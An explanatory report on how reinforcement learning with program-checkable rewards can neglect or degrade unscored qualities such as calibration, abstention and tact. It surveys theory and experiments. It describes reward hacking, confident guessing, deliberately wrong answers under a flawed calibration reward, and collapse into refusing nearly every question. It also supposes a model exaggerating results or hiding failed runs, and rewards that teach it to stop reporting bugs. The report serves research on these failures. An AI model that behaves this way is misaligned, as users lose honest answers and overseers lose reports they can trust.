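# Which values are lost when AI training rewards only what can be checked

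## What "objectively checkable" means and why unchecked qualities can be lost

A language model is a program that produces text, and developers build one in stages. They first train it on a large amount of existing writing, which makes it able to continue almost any text. They then shape how it answers people, in a stage called post-training. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, the answers are scored, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The scores used to come mostly from a second model trained to imitate human preferences. Since late 2024, developers have relied increasingly on scores that a program can compute, which take few resources to produce and are harder to exploit.

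People also want a model to do things that such scores don't measure, like admit when it doesn't know, break bad news kindly, and give advice that still looks good in a year. Training on what can be checked might leave these qualities intact or weaken them, depending on how the reward works and what "checkable" means.

### How a reward shapes a model

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on a score that a program computes. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines it by its "automatically checkable" signals, as opposed to models of human preference. Lambert, who helped coin the term, gives an example in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The prompt asks for the sum of all primes below 20. The model works through the addition and puts its result in a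 box, a pattern-matching rule extracts the boxed number, and the reward is 1 if that number is 77, regardless of how the model reached it. For code, the verifier (the program that decides whether an answer passes) runs the submitted function on inputs with known outputs and commonly gives a reward of 1 only if every test passes. Lambert contrasts this with a request to explain opportunity cost, where no definitive answer exists and a scorer has to weigh clarity and helpfulness.

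Training uses an algorithm to turn scores into adjustments to the model. A common one is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), where the "policy" is the model being trained. For each prompt, the model produces a group of answers, say eight, and the verifier scores them all. GRPO then subtracts the group's average from each score. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) explains that answers above the average get a positive "advantage" and those below it a negative one. If three of the eight are right, the average is 0.375, so each right answer has an advantage of 0.625 and each wrong one has −0.375. Training makes the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less so. Two answers with the same score therefore get the same treatment, however much they differ in manner. The advantage also applies to the whole answer. *PaperGym* (2026), which describes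 RLVR as the dominant way of post-training models for reasoning, notes that GRPO treats every token (a word or piece of a word) uniformly, so training reinforces an unfounded expression of confidence in a correct answer as much as the arithmetic.

Most requests have no boxed answer, and rubric rewards are an attempt to carry the method over to them. A rubric is a list of written criteria with weights. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question, working from a reference answer. In the explicit version of their method another model, the judge, marks each criterion 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not, and the reward is the weighted share:

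r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Here cⱼ is the mark on criterion j and wⱼ is its weight: 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.8 for a pitfall to avoid. On a rubric with one of each, an answer that meets everything except the optional criterion scores 2.5/2.8, or 0.89. If there is only one criterion and a program checks it, the formula reduces to RLVR. Some criteria are presence-based and reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Others are absence-based and reward it for avoiding something, such as a false claim. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) gives absence-based criteria negative weights, so an answer loses points when the fault appears. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) combines program-verified and judge-scored criteria in a single GRPO reward, so RLVR and rubric training no longer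 have to be separate stages.

### Three ways to settle a question

HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, claims to use "self-contained, objective criteria" in a passage quoted in Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*. "Objective" can hardly mean the same thing here as it does for the sum of the primes, because no simple matching rule can determine whether an answer urged the right patient to go to hospital. The word has at least three meanings.

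RLVR uses a *check by program*, which gives the same result each time it is run on the same output. The check is objective only in that sense, because a person still chose the answer key or wrote the tests, and the program confirms only that the output fits them.

A *check by agreement* is available when independent judges who apply the same written criterion to the same answer reach the same verdict. Agreement comes in degrees. Pharmacists should agree almost perfectly on whether an answer states the maximum daily dose, but much less on whether it is suitably reassuring. Detailed criteria help. Wolfe reports that rubrics brought expert humans and judge models closer together on MultiChallenge, a benchmark of difficult multi-turn conversations. But judges who share a bias can agree on a wrong verdict. Judge models, for example, tend to favour longer answers.

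Another kind is the *check by outcome*, which a later event settles. Examples are whether a forecast storm arrives and whether the next programmer can extend the code or has to rewrite it. In one way, no check is more objective. But the result comes late, and there is rarely anything to compare it with, because nobody sees how a patient, for example, would have fared on different advice.

A program can check whether a model is honest about its uncertainty if the model states its confidence and an answer key exists. Of the answers given at 70% confidence, about 70% should be right. The program can even grade answers one at a time with a proper scoring rule, a formula under which a model gets the best expected score by stating its true probability. For forecasts, the outcome eventually provides the answer key. Much RLVR leaves this kind of honesty unchecked only because it rewards nothing but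 correct answers. Without a key, judges can agree that an answer contains a caveat, but to agree that the caveat was warranted, they would have to know how uncertain the matter really is.

Tact fits none of the three well. A program can count apologies, but the count doesn't measure tact. Judges may agree on whether a reply acknowledges someone's bereavement, but a stock phrase meets that criterion as well as a thoughtful sentence does, and sometimes it is more tactful not to mention the death. The other person's later reaction is some evidence, though people also react well to flattery. Tu and colleagues list several related targets that programs can verify only weakly or not at all, including whether a refusal was appropriate and whether a long conversation achieved its purpose.

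Long-run consequences can, almost by definition, be checked by outcome, but they arrive too late for GRPO, which requires scores before the next adjustment. Trainers can instead use a stand-in, such as whether the tests pass now or whether judges agree that the plan looks prudent, though the judges are then agreeing on a forecast.

Whether a quality is unchecked depends on the particular score. Calibration may go unchecked because nobody included it in the score, tact because nobody can define it well, and long-run consequences because nobody knows them yet. These problems need very different remedies, but the argument for expecting a loss is the same in all three cases.

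### The argument for neglect

Kyars writes in *What is RLVR?*, the opening of an online textbook, that "the more verifiable a task, the more we can improve it", and that writing is extremely unverifiable. This alone implies only that some qualities will improve more slowly than others. The stronger claim, that unscored qualities are lost *because* others are scored, is much older than language models.

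The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, took up a controversy of the day over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to give up encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and good speaking and writing in order to drill the basic skills on the test. In the model, a worker divides effort among several tasks at some personal cost. The employer sees noisy signals of some tasks and pays a wage that rises in a straight line with them. Let task 1 be teaching basic skills, which the test measures, and task 2 teaching higher-order thinking, which nothing measures. The best rate of pay for test results is then a fraction with this numerator:

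B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂ / C₂₂

B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on the first and second tasks. C₁₂ is the amount by which effort on one task raises the marginal cost of effort on the other, and C₂₂ is the rate at which the second task's marginal cost rises. The denominator accounts for risk and noise in the test. When the tasks compete, C₁₂ is positive and the best rate of test pay falls, possibly below zero. It falls further when the unmeasured task is more valuable. When the tasks help each other, C₁₂ is negative and test pay should rise. The scheme's opponents could therefore be right about schools where the tasks compete, and its supporters about schools where they help each other.

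A second case in the same paper is closer to tact. A homeowner hiring a building contractor can measure timely completion but not "courtesy, attention to detail, or helpful advice". Suppose the contractor can move hours freely between the two, and a job with none of the unmeasured qualities is worthless. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best contract of this kind pays a fixed wage with no bonus, even if the contractor does not mind risk, because any bonus for speed would lead the contractor to spend every hour on speed. The fixed wage works only because the model assumes that people enjoy work up to a point and will supply that much effort unpaid, in whatever proportions the client prefers. In another version of the model, the unmeasured task is looking after an asset whose value changes slowly, and the employer again does best to pay no bonus for current output.

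Carried over to a language model, the argument needs three premises, and they are not equally secure.

The score nearly always omits some quality, since twenty criteria do not cover everything that makes an answer good. Under GRPO, two answers that differ only in an omitted quality get the same advantage.

It is harder to establish that the omitted quality competes with the scored ones. A teacher has a fixed number of hours, but it is less obvious what is scarce for a model. Training runs cap the length of a response, at 5,000 tokens in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, but a kind sentence takes perhaps twenty. Qualities are more likely to compete over the content of the response. A model cannot both commit to an answer and abstain. It also cannot cover fifteen rubric items in a reply that still reads as if someone had picked out the two that mattered to this patient. Whether a given quality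 competes with the scored ones has to be established case by case.

The remaining premise, that training pushes hard to raise the score, has good support. Lambert notes that ordinary fine-tuning on example answers makes one or two passes over its data, whereas RLVR can make hundreds or thousands over the same few problems. Developers often add a penalty for straying from a reference copy of the model, but the run in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* had no effective penalty of this kind. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, reports that the model being trained could drift far from the original reference over thousands of steps, and that the engineers periodically replaced the reference with the latest version of the model. A penalty with an updated reference limits how fast the model changes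 more than how far it can eventually move from the original.

### A worked example and a theorem

In a simple example, a model divides one unit of effort between a checked quality, which gets c, and an unchecked quality, which gets u, so c + u = 1. The true value of the result is √c + √u, so each extra bit of effort on a quality adds less than the last. An even split gives the highest true value, 2√0.5, or about 1.41. If the reward is √c alone, training moves all the effort to the checked quality. The reward then reaches its maximum of 1, but the true value is only 1.

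Suppose the reward also includes a weak measure of the other quality, so that it becomes √c + 0.3√u. The optimum then has √u = 0.3√c, which gives u only 8% of the effort, yet the true value rises to about 1.25. This recovers nearly 60% of the loss with less than a third of the proper weight on u. Much of that recovery comes from the square root, which rises steeply near zero. If a little effort achieved nothing for a quality, a small weight on it might recover nothing.

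Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a much more general result in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They assume that a person cares about several attributes of the world and that more of any attribute is always better, but limited resources prevent all of them from rising forever. A machine optimises an objective that includes only some of these attributes. Their first theorem is that if the process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly, spend the freed resources on an included attribute, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

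Under their main theorem, optimisation will end below any given level of utility, however low, if the minimum value of an unmentioned attribute is low enough. The theorem assumes that the machine pushes its objective to the limit and, roughly, that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. In their example, the designer of a content recommendation system values advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being equally, and the squares of the four can sum to at most 100. Optimising revenue and engagement raises total utility at first, but the total then levels off and falls. The same happens with every other pair. The best possible total is 20, with five of each attribute, but the total is only 14.1 when everything goes to two attributes and the others are at zero.

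It is debatable how much of this applies to a chatbot. The main theorem requires attributes to have very low minimum values, and a single reply can only be so curt, though the minimum may be much lower for advice that people act on. The result about final states carries over more easily, but real training stops well before any limit, possibly while true value is still rising. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that there are two ways to avoid the loss. If the machine can hold the unmentioned attributes fixed, every gain in the score is a real gain. Utility also improves if the person keeps replacing the objective, each time naming the attributes that matter most at the margin, provided that the machine wastes nothing and moves slowly relative to the updates.

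### When the conclusion fails

The machine in that theorem values only its score, but a trained model also has values it absorbed earlier. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, add a term for these values when they apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to AI training. If w is the true importance of a quality and r is its weight in the reward, the model behaves as if a checked quality had the weight λr + (1 − λ)w and an unchecked one had only (1 − λ)w. The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which behaviour follows the evaluation rather than the values already absorbed. If r and w are 1 and λ is 0.7, the weights are 1 and 0.3, as in the worked example. The recovery from 1 to 1.25 could therefore come from a weak measure or from the remains of earlier training.

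Wang and Huang prove that whenever λ is above zero, unchecked qualities get less effort than they should. They conclude that reward hacking (a rising score while the wanted quality stalls or falls) is a structural equilibrium and not a correctable bug. This conclusion is stronger than the proof alone supports. The proof compares the trained model with an ideal division of effort, not with the same model before training, so tact could still improve, though by less than it might have. The proof also treats λ as a constant, and Wang and Huang leave a dynamic version for future work. It therefore doesn't answer the most important question here, which is whether long training on a narrow score erodes what a model absorbed earlier.

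The loss may also not appear if checked and unchecked qualities help each other. For example, a habit of rechecking one's work can improve both the answer and the sense of how far to trust it. Wang and Huang accept that an unchecked quality can "free-ride" in this way, but argue that this reduces the distortion without removing it unless the two qualities are perfectly correlated. The evidence on calibration is mixed, as one would expect from the argument if the sign of C₁₂ varies. Tu and colleagues found that calibration got worse after reasoning training in two sizes of the Qwen model and improved in DeepSeek's much larger model. They call such side effects "neither inevitable nor unique to RLVR".

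Unchecked qualities may not compete with correctness at all. If polite and impolite answers are right equally often, GRPO doesn't systematically push against politeness, though politeness may still drift. Models also tend to write longer answers after this kind of training, which can leave more room for both correctness and other qualities. A quality that earlier training made habitual may also survive because the new reward doesn't penalise it.

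### Missed, neglected and degraded

Three claims about checkable rewards need different evidence, though people who worry about these rewards often confuse them. A measure *misses* a quality when two answers that differ in that quality get the same score. Researchers can establish this without training a model. A study that compares a checklist with expert ratings of the same performances can show that the checklist misses something, but not that candidates have stopped doing it. Training *neglects* a quality when the checked qualities improve and this one does not. Showing this takes measurements before and after training. Training *degrades* a quality when it makes that quality worse than it was in the base model, the model before that training. Showing this requires the base model's level and some reason to attribute the decline to the reward rather than to something else that changed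 at the same time, ideally a second run that differs only in the reward.

In the worked example, whether training improves the model depends on whether it neglects or degrades the unchecked quality. Suppose the base model puts a quarter of a unit of effort into each quality, for a true value of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and training raises the total effort to one unit. If training neglects u, leaving it at a quarter, c rises to three quarters and the true value rises to 1.37, close to the maximum of 1.41. If training reduces u to zero, c rises to one and the true value stays at 1. The score rises from 0.5 to 0.87 with neglect and to 1 with degradation, so a developer choosing between the two models by score alone would pick the degraded one, which is no better than the base model.

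## Accuracy-only scoring and honesty about uncertainty

Scoring that rewards only right answers discourages a model from admitting that it doesn't know. In the usual set-up for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a right answer scores 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. A blind guess at a stranger's birthday therefore has about a 1 in 365 chance of scoring 1, while saying "I don't know" has none. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove the general case in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. If a grader marks answers only as right or wrong and gives no credit for abstaining (declining because the answer is unknown or the question has none), some guess always has a higher expected score than abstaining, whatever the model believes about the answer.

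The same problem affects the benchmarks that developers use to compare finished models. Of ten influential benchmarks Kalai and colleagues examined, only one, WildBench, gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even on WildBench, a judge following the instructions might give "I don't know" 3 or 4 points out of 10, because it doesn't help the user, but give 5 or 6 to an answer with factual errors.

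On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and abstained on 2.6%. GPT-5-mini, also from OpenAI, answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on 63.2%. By accuracy alone, o4-mini is the better model, although it gave almost four times as many false answers. When the prompt told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8% and o4-mini's stayed at about 20%, which shows that GPT-5-mini had scored lower only because it abstained.

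Models start guessing before this scoring begins. Kalai and colleagues also prove, in a simplified setting, that a model trained to continue text will state falsehoods at a rate at least roughly equal to the share of facts that appear only once in that text. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every sentence it learned from was true. Later training could correct the guessing, but an accuracy-only score doesn't encourage this. The theory therefore predicts that such training will at least neglect honesty about uncertainty. Only experiments can show whether it also makes models less honest about uncertainty.

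### Penalties for wrong answers

The incentive changes if wrong answers cost something. Let p be the probability that the model's best answer is right, and let a wrong answer cost L points while abstaining still earns 0. The expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p)L

which is positive only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the examiner sets L = t/(1 − t). For a threshold of 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model that is 80% sure then expects 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points from answering, and one that is 70% sure expects 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 and should abstain. An examiner can create the same incentive without a penalty by giving 0.75 points for abstaining.

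Examinations that deduct marks for wrong answers rely on this arithmetic, usually with a much lower threshold. If a multiple-choice question has five options and a wrong answer loses a quarter of a mark, the threshold is 0.2, which is the chance that a blind guess is right. Blind guessing therefore gains nothing on average, but a candidate who can rule out one option has a 25% chance and should guess. The scoring still rewards candidates for presenting a weak hunch as an answer. That may be fine in an examination, where a wrong answer harms nobody, but a threshold for medical advice would have to be far higher.

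Candidates also know the rule before they start. AI evaluations have traditionally applied penalties only when computing the score, so the model can't adjust to them. Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubric" questions, which state in the prompt how errors and abstentions count. In February 2026 they tried this on four leading models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered the SimpleQA questions under stated thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, which correspond to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9.

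With one exception, the models abstained more as the threshold rose. At a penalty of 1, stating the rule raised every model's score, from 0.02 to 0.22 for Grok 4 and from 0.07 to 0.14 for Claude Opus 4.5. But at penalties of 3 and 9, the models did not abstain nearly enough. All four scored below zero, which is worse than if they had answered "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions.

The same experiment tested a simple remedy in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. This lowered every model's accuracy (GPT-5 fell from 0.49 to 0.42) but raised every model's score when wrong answers carried a stated penalty of 1 (GPT-5 rose from 0.18 to 0.30). A developer who selects models by accuracy would therefore discard a method that reduces false answers.

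These results show that four widely used models were overconfident when the stakes were explicit. They can't show why, because the developers have not published the rewards they used. The right threshold also depends on the harm a mistake would do, which is small for an invented acronym and large for an invented capacity limit on a lift. Users rarely state that harm as a number, so a model could follow every stated penalty perfectly and still misjudge the stakes of an ordinary question.

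### What reasoning training does to abstention

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and some leave out a necessary fact. In one example, a dog's owner asks what dose of prednisone to give at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't give the dog's weight. Another model judged whether each response abstained, and its judgments agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample. Across 20 models, size had almost no effect on abstention.

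Training two models to reason at length reduced their abstention by 24% on average, compared with the models they were built from. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training concentrates on. Allowing one of the two, s1.1, to reason for longer improved its accuracy, while its abstention stayed level or fell. However, both models had learned from worked reasoning written by other models, so an accuracy reward could have affected them only indirectly, through those other models.

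Tülu 3, an open model, provides better evidence about the reward itself than the comparison of finished models. Its developers released a checkpoint after each stage of post-training, so abstention can be measured before and after training with that reward. Abstention mostly improved during the first two stages, which used example answers and then preference data (comparisons between responses), although it fell on questions with missing context. It then declined in the RLVR stage. There was no parallel run with a different reward, so some other feature of that stage, such as its use of mathematics problems, might be responsible.

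In September 2026, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues reached a similar result with more pairs of models in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*. They tested reasoning models from six families against their instruction-tuned versions, which had learned to follow requests without the extra reasoning training. The prompt warned that information might be missing and told the model to abstain if it was. Even with this warning, the reasoning models did worse at abstaining than at answering, while the instruction-tuned models did better at abstaining. In a small study, 83 people recognised unanswerable questions more reliably than any of the reasoning models.

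Part of the gap between answering and abstaining could reflect better answering, since reasoning training improves that too. But on unanswerable questions, the models identified the missing information within about the first quarter of their reasoning, then carried on. Kirichenko and colleagues likewise found that models expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite final answer. A system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) that described when to abstain helped considerably, though they regard it as a workaround for an underlying inability to reason about uncertainty. But if models notice the problem and a prompt can change the outcome, they still have at least some of that ability. They seem to have become less likely to abstain once they notice that information is missing, and a reward for final answers would act on that step.

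*DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) compares the same model weights with and without extended reasoning, using models that let users turn it on and off. The benchmark asks about features of the game Minecraft, including 300 questions on features that appeared after the available documentation ended. When models had no access to documents, turning reasoning on reduced correct abstention in 8 of 13 models, by 14 percentage points on average, and raised it in none. Most of the lost abstentions became denials. For example, a model might say that copper horse armour doesn't exist when it has no way of knowing. The result depends on counting such denials as failures, and when documents were available the effect varied from model to model.

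Accuracy rewards do not always discourage abstention. Tsvilodub and colleagues trained several small reasoning models on a mix of questions, about 60% of which were unanswerable and had abstention as the correct response. Training with only an accuracy reward improved abstention substantially and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by only about 2 percentage points. Another reward, which also penalised reasoning after the model had detected that information was missing, shortened the reasoning by 44% and had a similar effect on answering.

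Part of the harm from an accuracy-only reward therefore comes from the choice of training questions. If every question has an answer, abstaining is always marked wrong. Adding questions whose correct response is "this cannot be answered" lets a program or judge mark abstaining as right. This works for questions that nobody could answer as written, but not for those that have an answer the model doesn't know. For these, the reward has to take account of how likely the model is to be right.

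### Paying for an honest probability

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state its confidence as a number and included that number in the reward. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). If q is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1, the reward is

correctness − (q − correctness)²

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a proper scoring rule that forecasters have long used.

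The experiment started from Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters, and used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. The researchers removed one of the two relevant paragraphs from a third of the examples and both from another third, and left the rest intact. Every example still had eight paragraphs, so the length did not reveal whether evidence was missing. They trained two copies of the model on 20,000 of these examples, one with the ordinary correctness reward and the other with the RLCR reward. Both used GRPO with no penalty for drifting from the base model. They then tested both copies on HotpotQA and on six unfamiliar sets of questions covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

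To measure calibration error, answers were sorted into ten bins by stated confidence. The error is the average gap between each bin's average confidence and its share of right answers, with more weight given to bins with more answers. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0.

| | Base model | RLVR | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on HotpotQA | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration error on HotpotQA | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
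| Accuracy on unfamiliar tasks | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error on unfamiliar tasks | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

RLCR nearly eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA while reducing accuracy by less than one percentage point. Compared with the base model, RLVR worsened calibration on unfamiliar tasks but improved it on HotpotQA. The HotpotQA improvement seems to contradict the idea that accuracy rewards encourage overconfidence.

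If a model's stated confidence is always 100%, its calibration error equals its error rate. The RLVR model's error rates, 37% on HotpotQA and 46% on the unfamiliar tasks, exactly matched its calibration errors, and its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its stated confidence was evidently close to 100% almost always. The same calculation puts the base model's average confidence at about 93% in both settings. So RLVR probably made the model more confident on HotpotQA too, and calibration improved there only because accuracy rose by 23 points. On the unfamiliar tasks, accuracy hardly changed, so the added confidence made calibration worse. This may also explain some of the mixed results that Tu and colleagues reported, since a model can become better calibrated just by being right more often.

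Because the two copies shared a base model and training data, comparing them is close to the ideal test for degradation. Their prompts did differ, as only the RLCR copy was told to analyse its uncertainty before giving a number. But when Damani and colleagues added the analysis to the RLVR model, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34, and when they removed it from the RLCR model, the error rose only from 0.03 to 0.09, so the reward was responsible for most of the difference.

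A second experiment, on mathematics problems, had the same pattern. Calibration error on mathematics was 0.39 for the base model, 0.26 after RLVR and 0.10 after RLCR. On unfamiliar tasks it was 0.45, 0.49 and 0.25. These results are good evidence that, for this one model, an accuracy-only reward modestly degraded calibration outside the training subject and a different reward would have improved it. But an error of 0.21 or 0.25 is still large, and the RLCR model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be right.

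### Why the squared score works and the logarithmic one fails

Under RLCR a right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its true probability, and its expected reward is then p². Because p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If that answer has a 60% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.36 when the model states 60% confidence and 0.20 when it states 100%. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero earns 0, and the expected reward for an honest attempt is never lower.

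This last property is easy to lose. The logarithmic score is another proper scoring rule. When a trainer adds it to the correctness reward, a right answer earns 1 + ln q and a wrong one earns ln(1 − q). A model that is half sure and says so expects

0.5 + ln 0.5 ≈ −0.19

If the model instead writes an answer that is certain to be wrong and states a confidence of zero, it earns ln 1 = 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) calculate in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that the model is better off doing this whenever a real answer would have less than about a 65% chance of being right.

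The squared score has the same flaw if its weight is too large. With a weight of k on the squared term, an honest answer has an expected reward of p − kp(1 − p). At k = 2, this is negative for every p between 0 and one half, so training should again favor answers that are sure to be wrong on harder questions. At k = 1, the RLCR setting, the expected reward is never negative.

Tan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with these rewards to see whether the flaw mattered in practice. On a version of HotpotQA with missing evidence, the model trained for correctness alone answered 63% of the easy questions and 21% of the hard ones correctly. Adding the logarithmic term cut those figures to 20% and 2%. On a difficult mathematics set, it cut accuracy from 39–53%, depending on difficulty, to almost zero. Some responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The RLCR reward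 kept accuracy close to that of the correctness-only model. So did a logarithmic term with about a fifth of the weight, which suggests that the balance between the two terms matters as much as the formula. On the original HotpotQA, which has all the evidence, even the full logarithmic term did little harm.

A result in the same paper connects these rewards to penalties for guessing. The model can be treated as facing a series of exams on one question, each with its own threshold t and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. When it states a confidence of q, it takes every exam with a threshold below q and skips the rest. If the exam at threshold t has a weight of 2(1 − t), the total is 2q − q², or 1 − (1 − q)², for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, which is exactly the RLCR reward. A trainer who uses this reward doesn't have to decide in advance how serious a mistake will be, because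 the user can apply a threshold later.

That assumes the user looks at the number. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could give only false answers and still be perfectly calibrated if it attached 0% confidence to each. For readers who ignore low-confidence warnings, withholding the answer may be better. Calibrated numbers also don't guarantee careful wording, since RLCR trains a figure in a separate confidence field and the reward doesn't depend on whether the rest of the response sounds certain.

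### The price of abstention

Rewarding abstention directly can teach a model to refuse almost every question. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as a search agent, which looks things up over several steps before answering. A right answer scored 1, a wrong one scored 0, and abstaining scored a fixed amount. By the earlier arithmetic, a reward of 0.05 for abstaining should discourage only answers with less than a 5% chance of being right. But when training began without any examples of successful searches, the model learned to refuse 99.9% of questions and got none right. With no reward for abstaining, the same training reached 49% accuracy.

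Zhang and colleagues attribute the collapse to refusal being much easier than a multi-step search. GRPO probably makes the collapse hard to reverse, because once every answer in a group is a refusal, all of them have the same score and none has a positive advantage, so nothing pushes the model back towards searching. The arithmetic describes the best policy, but training can settle on a bad one before the model is competent enough to find the best one.

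A model that had first learned from 5,000 example searches avoided this collapse but still lost accuracy. When the reward for abstaining rose from 0 to 0.6, precision, the share of attempted answers that were right, rose from 0.56 to 0.75, while accuracy over all questions fell from 0.55 to 0.44. Whether this is a good trade depends on how harmful wrong answers are. They fell from about 44% of all questions to 14%, so the model avoided roughly 2.6 wrong answers for each right answer it gave up.

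An adaptive reward achieved a better trade-off between wrong answers avoided and right answers lost. It gives more reward for abstaining on questions that an earlier version of the model usually got wrong, and less whenever the model starts refusing more often than expected. At the setting the researchers preferred, precision was 0.66 and accuracy 0.53, so the model avoided nearly seven wrong answers for each right one it lost. However, the adaptive reward left twice as many wrong answers as the fixed reward of 0.6, so a user for whom errors are very harmful might still prefer the fixed reward.

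Thakur and colleagues found a similar trade-off in models that other researchers had trained to abstain. One of them, the 3-billion-parameter Trust-Align, correctly abstained on 89.3% of unanswerable questions when given relevant documents, compared with 35.7% for the model it started from. But it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. The three abstention-trained models had about the same combinations of caution and helpfulness as the best ordinary models. The training had made them more cautious but no better at identifying which questions they could answer.

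How much accuracy a model seems to lose by learning to abstain also depends on the comparison. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions. Compared with the original model, abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 9.4% to 68.1%, and accuracy on answerable ones rose from 48.8% to 57.2%. But training without the unanswerable questions produced 67.5% accuracy and only 4.4% abstention. Compared with that version, the model trained on the mixture was about ten percentage points less accurate.

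The reward in this experiment also scores "I don't know" very differently depending on whether the question can be answered. On an unanswerable question, it earns 0.3, with another 0.7 if the model correctly identifies what is missing. On an answerable question, a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and "I don't know" loses a point. Without this penalty, the model refused 36.2% of answerable questions instead of 20.4%. But with it, a model that recognises a question as answerable and doesn't know the answer does better to invent one. In that case, the incentive to guess is stronger than under plain accuracy scoring. A reward can therefore teach a model to spot defective questions while discouraging it from admitting the limits of its own knowledge.

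### Confidence without an answer key

All of these remedies require someone to settle the answer in advance. RLCR compares the model's stated confidence with a known result, and the adaptive abstention reward uses the model's earlier success rate, which also depends on an answer key. Liang and colleagues needed a label for whether each question was answerable, plus a reference explanation of what was missing. Much of the work that people now give to models has no such key.

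Suppose a model runs a long series of experiments to develop a new training method and then writes up the results. It might present a small gain as a large one or leave out the runs that failed. If researchers had already measured a good method for the same task, they could compare the model's result with it and see how much the model exaggerated. They couldn't make this comparison for genuinely new work.

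A program could still check part of the write-up, for instance by comparing each reported figure with the experiment logs, and a trainer could deduct points for every mismatch. A claim that a method is "promising" or that a gain will carry over to larger models would be much harder to score. A proper scoring rule could be applied to a prediction about the larger model once someone had trained it, but the reward would come too late for the run that produced the write-up.

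A trainer might instead reward the model when a reviewer judges its claims justified, but nobody would have confirmed that judgment. Asking the model to report its own overstatements has a similar problem, since someone would still need to know whether the report was honest.

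## When the checker can confirm only one of two answers

For some questions, a program can confirm one answer but not the other. Suppose a model has to say whether a piece of code is correct. If it answers "buggy" and gives an input on which the code fails, a program can run the code and confirm the bug. But no number of passed tests can confirm "correct", because the code might fail on an input that wasn't tested. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on three sets of programming problems, 20% to 67% of the programs that passed a problem's public tests were still wrong, depending on the problem set and the model that wrote the code.

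Training that rewards the answer "correct" will therefore sometimes reward a false claim. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied when this teaches a model to stop reporting bugs.

### The threshold for honesty

The code task used short Python functions, half of which had a bug introduced by a single change. The model earned b for answering "correct", with no check. For answering "buggy", it earned r if its counterexample worked and nothing if it didn't. The success rate p is the share of the model's counterexamples that worked on buggy programs before reinforcement learning.

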